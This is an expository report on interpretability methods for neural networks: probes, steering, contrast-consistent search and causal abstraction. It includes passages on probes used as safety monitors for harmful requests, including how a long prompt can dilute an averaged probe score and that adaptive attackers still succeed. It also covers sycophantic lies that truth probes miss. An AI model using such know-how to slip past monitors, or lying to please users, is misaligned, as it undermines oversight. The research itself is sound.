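# Top-down and bottom-up ways of finding what neural networks compute

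## What it means to start from concepts or from the network itself

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters. An automatic training procedure adjusts these parameters until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not choose how the finished network gets from an input to an output, and they almost never know how it does so. Interpretability research tries to find out what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies their internal computation. Most of its recent work concerns language models, which take in text and predict how it continues.

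In what is usually called the top-down approach, researchers start with a concept they think the network represents, such as whether a statement is true, and search for the part that represents it. In the bottom-up approach, they divide the network's internals into parts by some general procedure, without deciding beforehand what the parts should mean, and then work out what each part does. The terms have caused some confusion because different writers use them for different contrasts.

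### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. It then passes these lists through a series of processing stages called layers. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

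Nearly all current language models use a design known as the transformer, in which each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one step of this as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part mainly moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the activation into a longer internal list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result again. The entries of that internal list are the MLP's neurons.

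A direction is a vector in the same space as a layer's activations, and its entries are the weights for adding several neurons' activations into one number. Suppose a layer has two neurons and produces the activation (3, 1). The activation's value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If a property of the input rises and falls with this value, a researcher who looks at either neuron alone will track that property less accurately.

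In this report, a concept is a property that a human can state and recognise in inputs or outputs. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not anybody has a name for it. Usage in the field is not settled. Barez and colleagues, for example, allow concepts that have no human description, and use "feature" only for structures in the activations that correspond to something humans can interpret.

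### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to take a network apart is neuron by neuron. Neuroscientists once considered the idea of a "grandmother cell", a brain cell that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare this idea with early work on image networks, where researchers collected the pictures that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for what they had in common. Often a neuron responded to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues define the term fairly strictly. The neuron must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its value must affect the network's behaviour on both.

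*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small artificial networks, notes that clean and polysemantic neurons occur side by side in the same layer. It also notes that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Attention heads, the separate units in a layer's attention part, can also be polysemantic.

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. A nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes that error. When the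 first two features are present together, each at strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, so anyone who inspects it will find it polysemantic.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they can fit a great many directions that are almost at right angles and interfere much less than these three. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the same tradeoff, in which the gain from extra features can outweigh the interference, mainly when the features are sparse (rarely active) and a nonlinear function can filter out the noise.

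Superposition occurs in toy networks but remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes it from polysemantic neurons, treating it as one possible cause of them. A result by Lecomte and others, cited by Barez and colleagues, supports this distinction. Polysemantic neurons appeared in their network even though it had enough neurons to give every feature its own. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

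The superposition picture assumes that features are directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. The second is that the length of a concept's vector represents its intensity. In symbols, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where h is the activation, each φ is a fixed direction and each α is a strength that depends on the input.

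The weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, has a good deal of support. Researchers can often read a concept off an activation with a simple linear formula, and can often change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, which is called steering. The strong version, that all concepts work this way, is false for some models. Some networks represent a property through several interacting subspaces, or in a form that only a nonlinear function can read.

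### Causal interventions

Even if a direction tracks a concept, the network may not use it, since an activation can contain information that affects nothing downstream. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, in which they change an internal value while the network runs and observe what happens to the output.

A recent experiment by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, shows the procedure. The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents" a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the experimenters measured the preference, m, as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They then looked for a circuit, that is, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out the task. To test a candidate circuit made of neurons they used mean ablation, which means that they replaced the value of every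 neuron outside the circuit with its average over a set of sentences, so that it no longer carried information about the sentence at hand. The score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" stands for the model with all the neurons ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full preference. The reverse test, completeness, ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, and there the same ratio should drop to 0.

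In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. It was as small as a circuit built from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small added network trained without labels to split activations into parts. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, where the compression step has already mixed the neurons together. Reading the neurons before that step made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

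This helps correct the view that neurons are useless as units of analysis. However, the main test used short template sentences and one grammatical rule, and a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if none of them has a single meaning.

### Roles for parts, and parts for roles

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which "identifies the roles of network components", from concept-based interpretability, which "identifies network components for given roles".

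Reverse engineering has three steps. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis, going back to an earlier step if it fails. They bring in human concepts at the second step, to describe a part that already exists. They often do this by collecting the inputs on which the part is most active and looking for what those inputs share.

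In concept-based work, researchers first name a concept, then assemble inputs that have it and inputs that lack it, and look for something inside the network that differs between the two. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the labelled concept from the network's activations. This approach can find only concepts that someone has thought of and defined precisely enough to build a dataset around. Researchers can start from an algorithm in the same way, by writing down the steps the network might follow and then looking for parts that carry them out.

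### Three contrasts under one pair of names

Much of the literature uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" for this division. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), top-down methods probe or steer with predefined concepts, while bottom-up methods recover structure "without imposing strong semantic priors". *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to networks designed to make every decision through a layer of named concepts. In the top-down version, someone chooses the list of concepts before training (a hematologist might list the visible traits of blood cells), while the bottom-up version derives the list from the images.

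*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), subtitled "a top-down approach to AI transparency", draws a different contrast, which concerns the unit of analysis. The contrast comes from a dispute in neuroscience between the Sherringtonian view, which explains cognition by the connections between neurons in circuits, and the Hopfieldian view, which explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Top-down in this sense means studying the whole representation rather than neurons and circuits.

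*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this usage and classifies causal intervention as bottom-up. That is a little odd, since Zou and colleagues themselves recommend intervening on representations by stimulating or suppressing the activity, removing it to see whether performance falls, and restoring it to see whether performance recovers.

Other papers draw the distinction differently. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe bottom-up work as starting with the smallest units and assembling them, and top-down work as starting with behaviour or coarse components and moving to finer ones. They acknowledge that the boundary often blurs in practice. *UniCog* (2026) describes top-down work as starting from observable behaviour and includes saliency maps,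 which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output.

Top-down methods need not be supervised, although people who name a concept in advance usually go on to label examples of it. Sharkey and colleagues list supervised against unsupervised as a separate way of sorting the field, and the main method in *Representation Engineering* shows why that is right. The experimenters choose a concept, such as truthfulness, and write a prompt that asks the model how much truthfulness a passage contains. They record the activation at the last token for a few dozen passages, pair the activations and subtract one from the other in each pair. They then run principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA is a statistical method that finds the directions along which data vary most, and the top direction becomes their "reading vector" for truthfulness. This method is top-down because it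 starts from a concept and takes the whole representation as its unit of analysis, but by default it extracts the direction without labels.

| Procedure | What comes first | Unit of analysis | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for a named concept | A concept | Usually a layer's whole activation | Yes |
| PCA of a layer on varied inputs | Data | A layer's whole activation | No |
| Circuit study of a chosen task | A task that researchers define | Neurons, attention heads and their connections | Right answers for the task, none for the parts |
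| Reading vector from prompts about a concept | A concept | A layer's whole activation | Not by default |

An ordinary probe is top-down in all three senses, which is probably why the three contrasts are so easy to confuse. But probes can also be used in a way that is top-down in only some of these senses. Some researchers have used a probe's weights to pick out the individual neurons that carry a concept, which makes the neuron the unit of analysis again.

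In 1991, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to a layer of a small network that read sentences word by word, and traced how its internal state changed with each word. PCA requires no concepts or labels chosen in advance, so the method is bottom-up by those two standards. It is top-down by the standard of *Representation Engineering*, however, because it analyzes the activation as a whole rather than individual neurons.

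A circuit study starts from a human concept, although most writers regard circuits as the model of bottom-up research and the parts studied are small. The researcher first decides that subject-verb agreement, for example, is a task, then writes sentences that isolate it and chooses a number that measures success. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call defining the task a concept-based step. They cite work by Miller and others, who found that a circuit can match the model's average performance on a task and still approximate it poorly on individual inputs. One possible reason is that the network computes what the researcher regards as a single task in more than one way.

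Of the three contrasts, only the order of work shows where a researcher's expectations enter the analysis. Here, top-down means starting from a concept or algorithm that a human has stated and looking for the part of the network that represents or implements it. Bottom-up means first splitting the network's internals into parts without naming any concept, then working out what the parts do. A circuit study of a chosen task combines the two approaches.

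### The same dispute in neuroscience

Brain researchers have argued about where to begin since cognitive neuroscience became a field. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses that history to guide people who study artificial networks.

The theory-led approach draws heavily on David Marr's proposal that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels. A cash register illustrates them (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the computational level, the register adds. At the level of representation and algorithm, it might use decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry to the next column. At the level of implementation, gears or silicon circuits carry out these steps. A theory-led researcher first states the function, then derives candidate algorithms, and only then looks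 for the parts that implement them.

Vilas and colleagues apply this to how a language model recalls facts. The function is to complete a triple such as (France, capital, ?) with "Paris". A candidate algorithm raises the score of everything associated with France, does the same for capitals, combines the scores and picks the highest. MLP layers are then a plausible place to look for the operation that raises the scores. An experiment could refute any of these statements.

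Starting from a theory is risky because the theory may be wrong, and a different mechanism may produce the same observations. Some neuroscientists, and later some interpretability researchers, feared being misled by bad theories and took the opposite approach. Its most ambitious form was the connectome, a map of the brain's connections at the finest possible detail. Researchers hoped that regularities in the map would eventually reveal how the brain produces its abilities. Vilas and colleagues cite the verdict that these efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". The clearest example is the small worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

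Vilas and colleagues give two reasons for the disappointment. The first is that the parts of a nervous system rarely match its functions one to one, so a complete list of parts does not provide a list of functions. The second is that nobody can examine everything, so researchers rely on preconceptions to decide which parts to record and which processes to look for. The comparison with artificial networks is imperfect, because a wiring diagram leaves out the activity that runs through the wires, whereas anyone with access to a model's files can record every activation and alter any of them. Interpretability researchers are therefore in a better position than anatomists, but they still face both problems. Polysemantic neurons, for example, are parts that do not match functions one to one.

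Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has described the field as the study of models "without a priori theories". Vilas and colleagues object that researchers still choose which component to study, at what level of detail, which conditions to perturb and which behaviours count as a response, and then interpret the results. Researchers can test the assumptions behind these choices if they write them down. Otherwise, the assumptions tend to pass into the conclusion unnoticed.

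Even PCA, which seems almost free of theory, assumes that whatever matters lies along perpendicular directions and that the directions with the most variation matter most. It also cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so if superposition is real, PCA will miss most of the features. Early work on single neurons assumed that the neuron was the natural unit. When polysemantic neurons undermined that assumption, many researchers instead assumed that the natural unit was a direction. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in 2026 suggest that the field may have abandoned the neuron too quickly.

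## Searching a network for a concept chosen in advance

Anyone who wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of a statement must first say what counts as true, and then turn that definition into data. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. State the concept.
2. Collect inputs that have it and inputs that lack it.
3. Run the inputs through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
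4. Fit a direction that separates the two groups.
5. Test the direction on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
6. Change the activations along the direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

The researcher's assumptions enter mainly in the first two steps. The last two steps can expose a mistake made there, but only if the mistaken interpretation and the correct one would lead to different results on the new inputs or in the intervention.

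### Fitting the direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, applied the first five steps to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They recorded the residual stream at the final full stop, because by then the attention layers can have gathered information from the whole sentence. At every layer they trained a linear probe:

P(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ))

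Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The resulting w is the candidate direction for truth.

A simpler recipe needs no training at all:

w = mean(positives) − mean(negatives)

The score of a new activation h is w · h, and the natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means. The difference of means includes every property on which the groups differ on average, while a trained probe can learn to ignore differences that do not help it predict the labels.

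Researchers often report a probe's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive input higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair in the wrong order has an AUROC of 0.

### When the examples differ in more than the concept

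Suppose a layer has two dimensions. Axis 1 represents the concept and axis 2 represents the formality of the text. In a clean dataset, the mean activation is (2, 0) for texts with the concept and (0, 0) for texts without it, so the difference between the means is w = (2, 0). The threshold is 2, the score of the midpoint (1, 0). An informal text with the concept, at (2, 0), scores 4, and a formal text without it, at (0, 2), scores 0. The probe classifies both correctly.

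Now suppose that every training text with the concept is also formal. The means are (2, 2) and (0, 0), so w = (2, 2), and the midpoint (1, 1) gives a threshold of 4. The formal text without the concept scores 2 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, and the informal text with the concept scores 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 4. Both scores equal the threshold, so the probe cannot distinguish the two texts. A more formal text without the concept, at (0, 3), scores 6, so the probe wrongly classifies it as having the concept.

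Testing on held-out texts from the same collection would not reveal the problem, since a typical positive there scores 8 and a typical negative scores 0. Steering might not reveal it either, because adding w to an activation moves it along axis 1. The output may well show more of the concept and also be more formal, which nobody was checking for.

The researcher can fix this by making half the texts in each group formal. The means become (2, 1) and (0, 1), and their difference is (2, 0) again. But this works only for a confound they have thought of.

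Example prompts meant to isolate one concept can easily differ in others by accident. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a pair meant to isolate formality. The formal prompt requests a professional email summarizing quarterly performance, and the informal one requests a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so the two also differ in audience and medium. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses more closely matched examples for the Big Five personality traits, with 200 pairs of sentences per trait and each pair matched for length, topic and syntax.

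### How well probes hold up on new data

Truth probes provide a real example of a confounded label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that early truth probes failed on simple negation. Poulis and colleagues traced this failure through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, their probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

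A direction that tracked whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern, because a match makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled both kinds of sentence. A researcher who studied only layer 7 and one who studied only a middle layer would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model has a general truth direction.

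Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on only one kind did well on the others. It did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model had given up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. It did similarly poorly when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. In that dataset, a true statement counts as the lie because it violates the user's expectation, so the result depends partly on what one calls lying.

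When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. However, such a direction could exist without the model representing truth as a single concept. If a model represented factual truth on axis 1 and honesty towards users on axis 2, the direction (1, 1) could classify both. Their steering results fit this explanation fairly well. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly reduced performance.

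A probe can fail on new data even when the activations still contain the information it was trained to find. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. A linear probe could do well on each dataset when trained on that dataset. But the relation between activations and correctness changed across datasets, especially for long answers, so a probe trained on one dataset predicted poorly on others where the relation was different.

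These failures have practical consequences, because developers now use probes to detect harmful requests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of each. The successors' directions for unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on the original prompt set changed by no more than 0.027, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a probe after an update. In a second test set, however, the same probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous, which suggests that they respond partly to alarming language.

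Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a different kind of shift. Their simplest probe for requests to help with cyberattacks averages a linear score over all the tokens of a prompt:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. If 20 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01 and the attack is invisible. Probes trained on short prompts did generalize badly to long ones. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that take the highest score in place of the average, though good performance across many kinds of input also required varied training data. They found it useful to pass uncertain cases to a language model, which had to look at fewer than 10% of the prompts. Google has put probes based on this work into its Gemini models. Attackers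 who adapt to the defence still succeed about as often as before.

*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a better result for a probe that detects binding errors, in which a model connects information in its prompt with the wrong entity. The probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence when the test used new vocabulary, new distracting prose or more interference. The advantage averaged 0.100 and was positive on all six models. With two changes combined, it stayed positive on five. These were controlled changes to an artificial task, which may be why the probe held up better than the monitors did on real traffic.

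### How much of the work the probe does

A probe is itself trained, so a powerful enough probe can learn a task from almost any activations that preserve the input. Its accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network computes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about English explains these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its category. They defined

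selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task was poor evidence about ELMo.

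The control also changed how ELMo's layers compared. The first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making each word's identity easier to read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but argues that the control task is too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorization is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels, so the probe doesn't need to be tuned for selectivity.

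Researchers still use control tasks, now often designed around a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognizing position. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, though such a control tests only the confound it was built for.

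### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A selective probe shows that a concept is easy to read from the activations. The network may still make no use of it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information and measuring the damage. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it used, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat a guess of the commonest label. For a single direction w, the deletion is

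h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves nothing of h along w. Removing many directions could hurt any network, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A probe could identify coarse parts of speech with 92.3% accuracy. Removing this information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions left it at 89.7%. A probe could also identify the first word of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information slightly raised BERT's accuracy, to 94.2%. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property affected BERT's accuracy.

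Two details limit these results. First, BERT could see the word it was predicting in this experiment. When the experimenters hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts reduced it to 56.9%, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.5%, so there was a small effect where there had been none. Second, to erase information about grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions alone lowered it to 12.3%. So little of BERT's activation was left that the experiment is weak evidence about grammar.

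Concept activation vectors, or CAVs, offer a test of influence that removes nothing. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed them for image networks. To study how stripes affect the recognition of zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, trains a linear classifier on their activations, and takes the unit vector v at right angles to its boundary. The sensitivity score for an image x is

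S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activation and h is here the network's score for "zebra" as a function of that activation. The gradient ∇h says how the score changes as each entry of the activation changes, so S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activation moves a very small distance towards "striped". The summary for the class, the TCAV score, is the fraction of zebra images with S(x) > 0.

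Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues refit the CAV, typically 500 times, with different random pictures as the negatives. They accept the concept only if the resulting TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This screens out meaningless concepts but not confounded ones. In the two-dimensional example, the confounded vector, scaled to unit length, is (0.71, 0.71). If the network's output depends only on formality, so that its gradient is (0, 1), then S = 0.71 for every input and the TCAV score is 1, even though the concept has no influence on the output. Changing the negatives will not help as long as all the positives are formal. Such associations can come from the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the clothes in the CEO photographs.

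### Steering and automated trait vectors

Adding or subtracting a direction is a stronger intervention than taking a gradient, because researchers can watch what the network then does. Representation engineering combines this kind of control with the reading vectors for concepts described in the previous section. To find a direction for a behaviour such as honesty, Zou and colleagues run the same material under two prompts, one that requires the behaviour and one that does not, and record the activations at each token of the response. They then get the direction by applying PCA to the differences, as they do for concepts. They can add it, subtract it, or delete it with the formula used in amnesic probing.

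On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the usual method of scoring answers by their probability gave an average accuracy of 32.3% across three Llama 2 chat models. Prompting the models to rate each answer's truthfulness gave 47.2%, and the reading vectors gave between 57% and 61%. Zou and colleagues infer that the models often give answers that they internally represent as false. But by their own classification of evidence, accuracy establishes only a correlation. The method also used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

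The persona-vector pipeline that Chen and others introduced in 2025 automates most of the remaining work. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a description of a character trait in ordinary language. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, reimplemented it for seven traits, including evil, humorous and sycophantic. For each trait they used five instructions that encourage it, five that encourage its opposite, and 20 questions likely to bring it out. The model answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another language model judged the answers, and the pipeline discarded any that scored below 50 out of 100 for showing the trait or for coherence. The persona vector v is the difference of means between the two sets of answers, with each activation averaged over the tokens of the answer. To steer, the researchers add a multiple of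 it at one layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative α towards its opposite.

Automation makes it easy to study many traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran the pipeline on 240. It also means that another language model defines the concept. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each trait's description, its five pairs of instructions and the rubric for judging the answers. If the model associates "playful" with exclamation marks, the instructions may elicit them and the rubric may reward them, and the vector will then partly represent exclamation marks.

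A long list of traits may not correspond to an equal number of separate directions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) started with nine candidate traits in one model and kept only three, "sycophantic", "evil" and "dishonest", as roughly independent.

Wu and Henriksson found that steering affected the quality of models' answers to school examination questions as well as their style. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the "humorous" vector lowered quality by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the opposites of all seven traits, including "factual" and "serious", lowered it too. They conclude that persona vectors often behave like general disturbances. However, the larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant effects, and both models received the same α, which may have been too high for the smaller one. A random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison, as random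 directions were for Elazar and colleagues. The vectors did carry some of their intended meaning, since the "evil" and "impolite" models tended to grade answers more harshly and the "optimistic" ones more leniently.

### Searching without labels

All these methods need someone who can recognize the concept to supply labels or write prompts. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to learn what information a model contains about questions that humans cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a partial solution called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It specifies truth by its logical properties and uses no examples labeled true or false.

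For each yes-no question they create two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They record both activations and subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from the first and the average of all the "No" activations from the second, so that the answer word itself no longer separates them. A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each text is true. Training minimizes

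L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy that by always answering 0.5, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to 0.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A misleading prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The training loss does not determine which side of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

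They argued that few other features would have the logical structure of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss cannot support this argument. For any yes-no property of the questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, let b be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = b and p⁻ = 1 − b. The first term is [b − (1 − (1 − b))]² = 0, and the second is also 0, because either b or 1 − b is 0. Every such property therefore gives a loss of zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can read the property from the activations, or that training would find it.

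The experimenters took film reviews, on which CCS normally recovers whether the review is positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the language model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, although others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not. In a less artificial version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review, and the probes learned to detect her opinion.

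PCA on the differences between paired activations behaved much like CCS, which suggests that CCS's results depend mostly on the paired texts and little on the logical loss. Zou and colleagues' reading vectors also come from PCA on differences, so the objection applies to them too, unless the prompts make the intended concept the largest remaining difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

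Farquhar and colleagues expect one version of this problem to persist in methods developed after CCS. A language model that can simulate many characters may represent what each of them believes, and those beliefs follow the same logical rules as the model's own. It is not obvious how a method that relies on those rules could distinguish the model's beliefs from the characters'.

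## Testing whether a network runs a hypothesised algorithm

Finding a direction for a concept shows at most that the network represents the concept and that changing that representation alters the output. A hypothesis about an algorithm also specifies which quantities the network computes from which others. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a hypothesis is true. To test one, researchers intervene on the algorithm and the network in matching ways and compare the results.

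### Swapping values between two runs

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues first write the hypothesis as a small causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. They then map each variable to a place in the network, such as a set of neurons. Finally, they swap values between two runs and check whether the network's output changes as the causal model predicts.

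Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might do this by adding the first two and then adding the third:

a = x + y

output = a + z

Suppose the hypothesis is that a network that adds x, y and z holds the intermediate sum a = x + y at a place L. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 9), and saves the activation at L. They then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at L with the saved one. This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Without the swap, the output is 6. Under the causal model, the swap changes a to 9 and leaves z at 3, so the output should become 12. If L holds y + z instead, the network adds the source's 14 to the base's 1 and gives 15. If L doesn't affect the output, the output stays 6.

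However, an output of 12 doesn't prove the hypothesis, because a place that holds only z would also produce it (1 + 2 + 9 = 12). Geiger and colleagues use the source (4, 5, 6), which rules out z but gives 12 for both x + y and y + z. The source (2, 4, 7) distinguishes all the cases below.

| What L holds | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 9 |
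| y + z | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| z alone | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The full condition requires the network and the causal model to agree for every pair of inputs. Inputs of three digits from 0 to 9 already give a million ordered pairs, and nobody could test every pair of sentences, so researchers test a sample. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Researchers have to choose them, and as the table shows, a poor choice can make a wrong hypothesis look right.

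The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the causal model's answer / swaps tested

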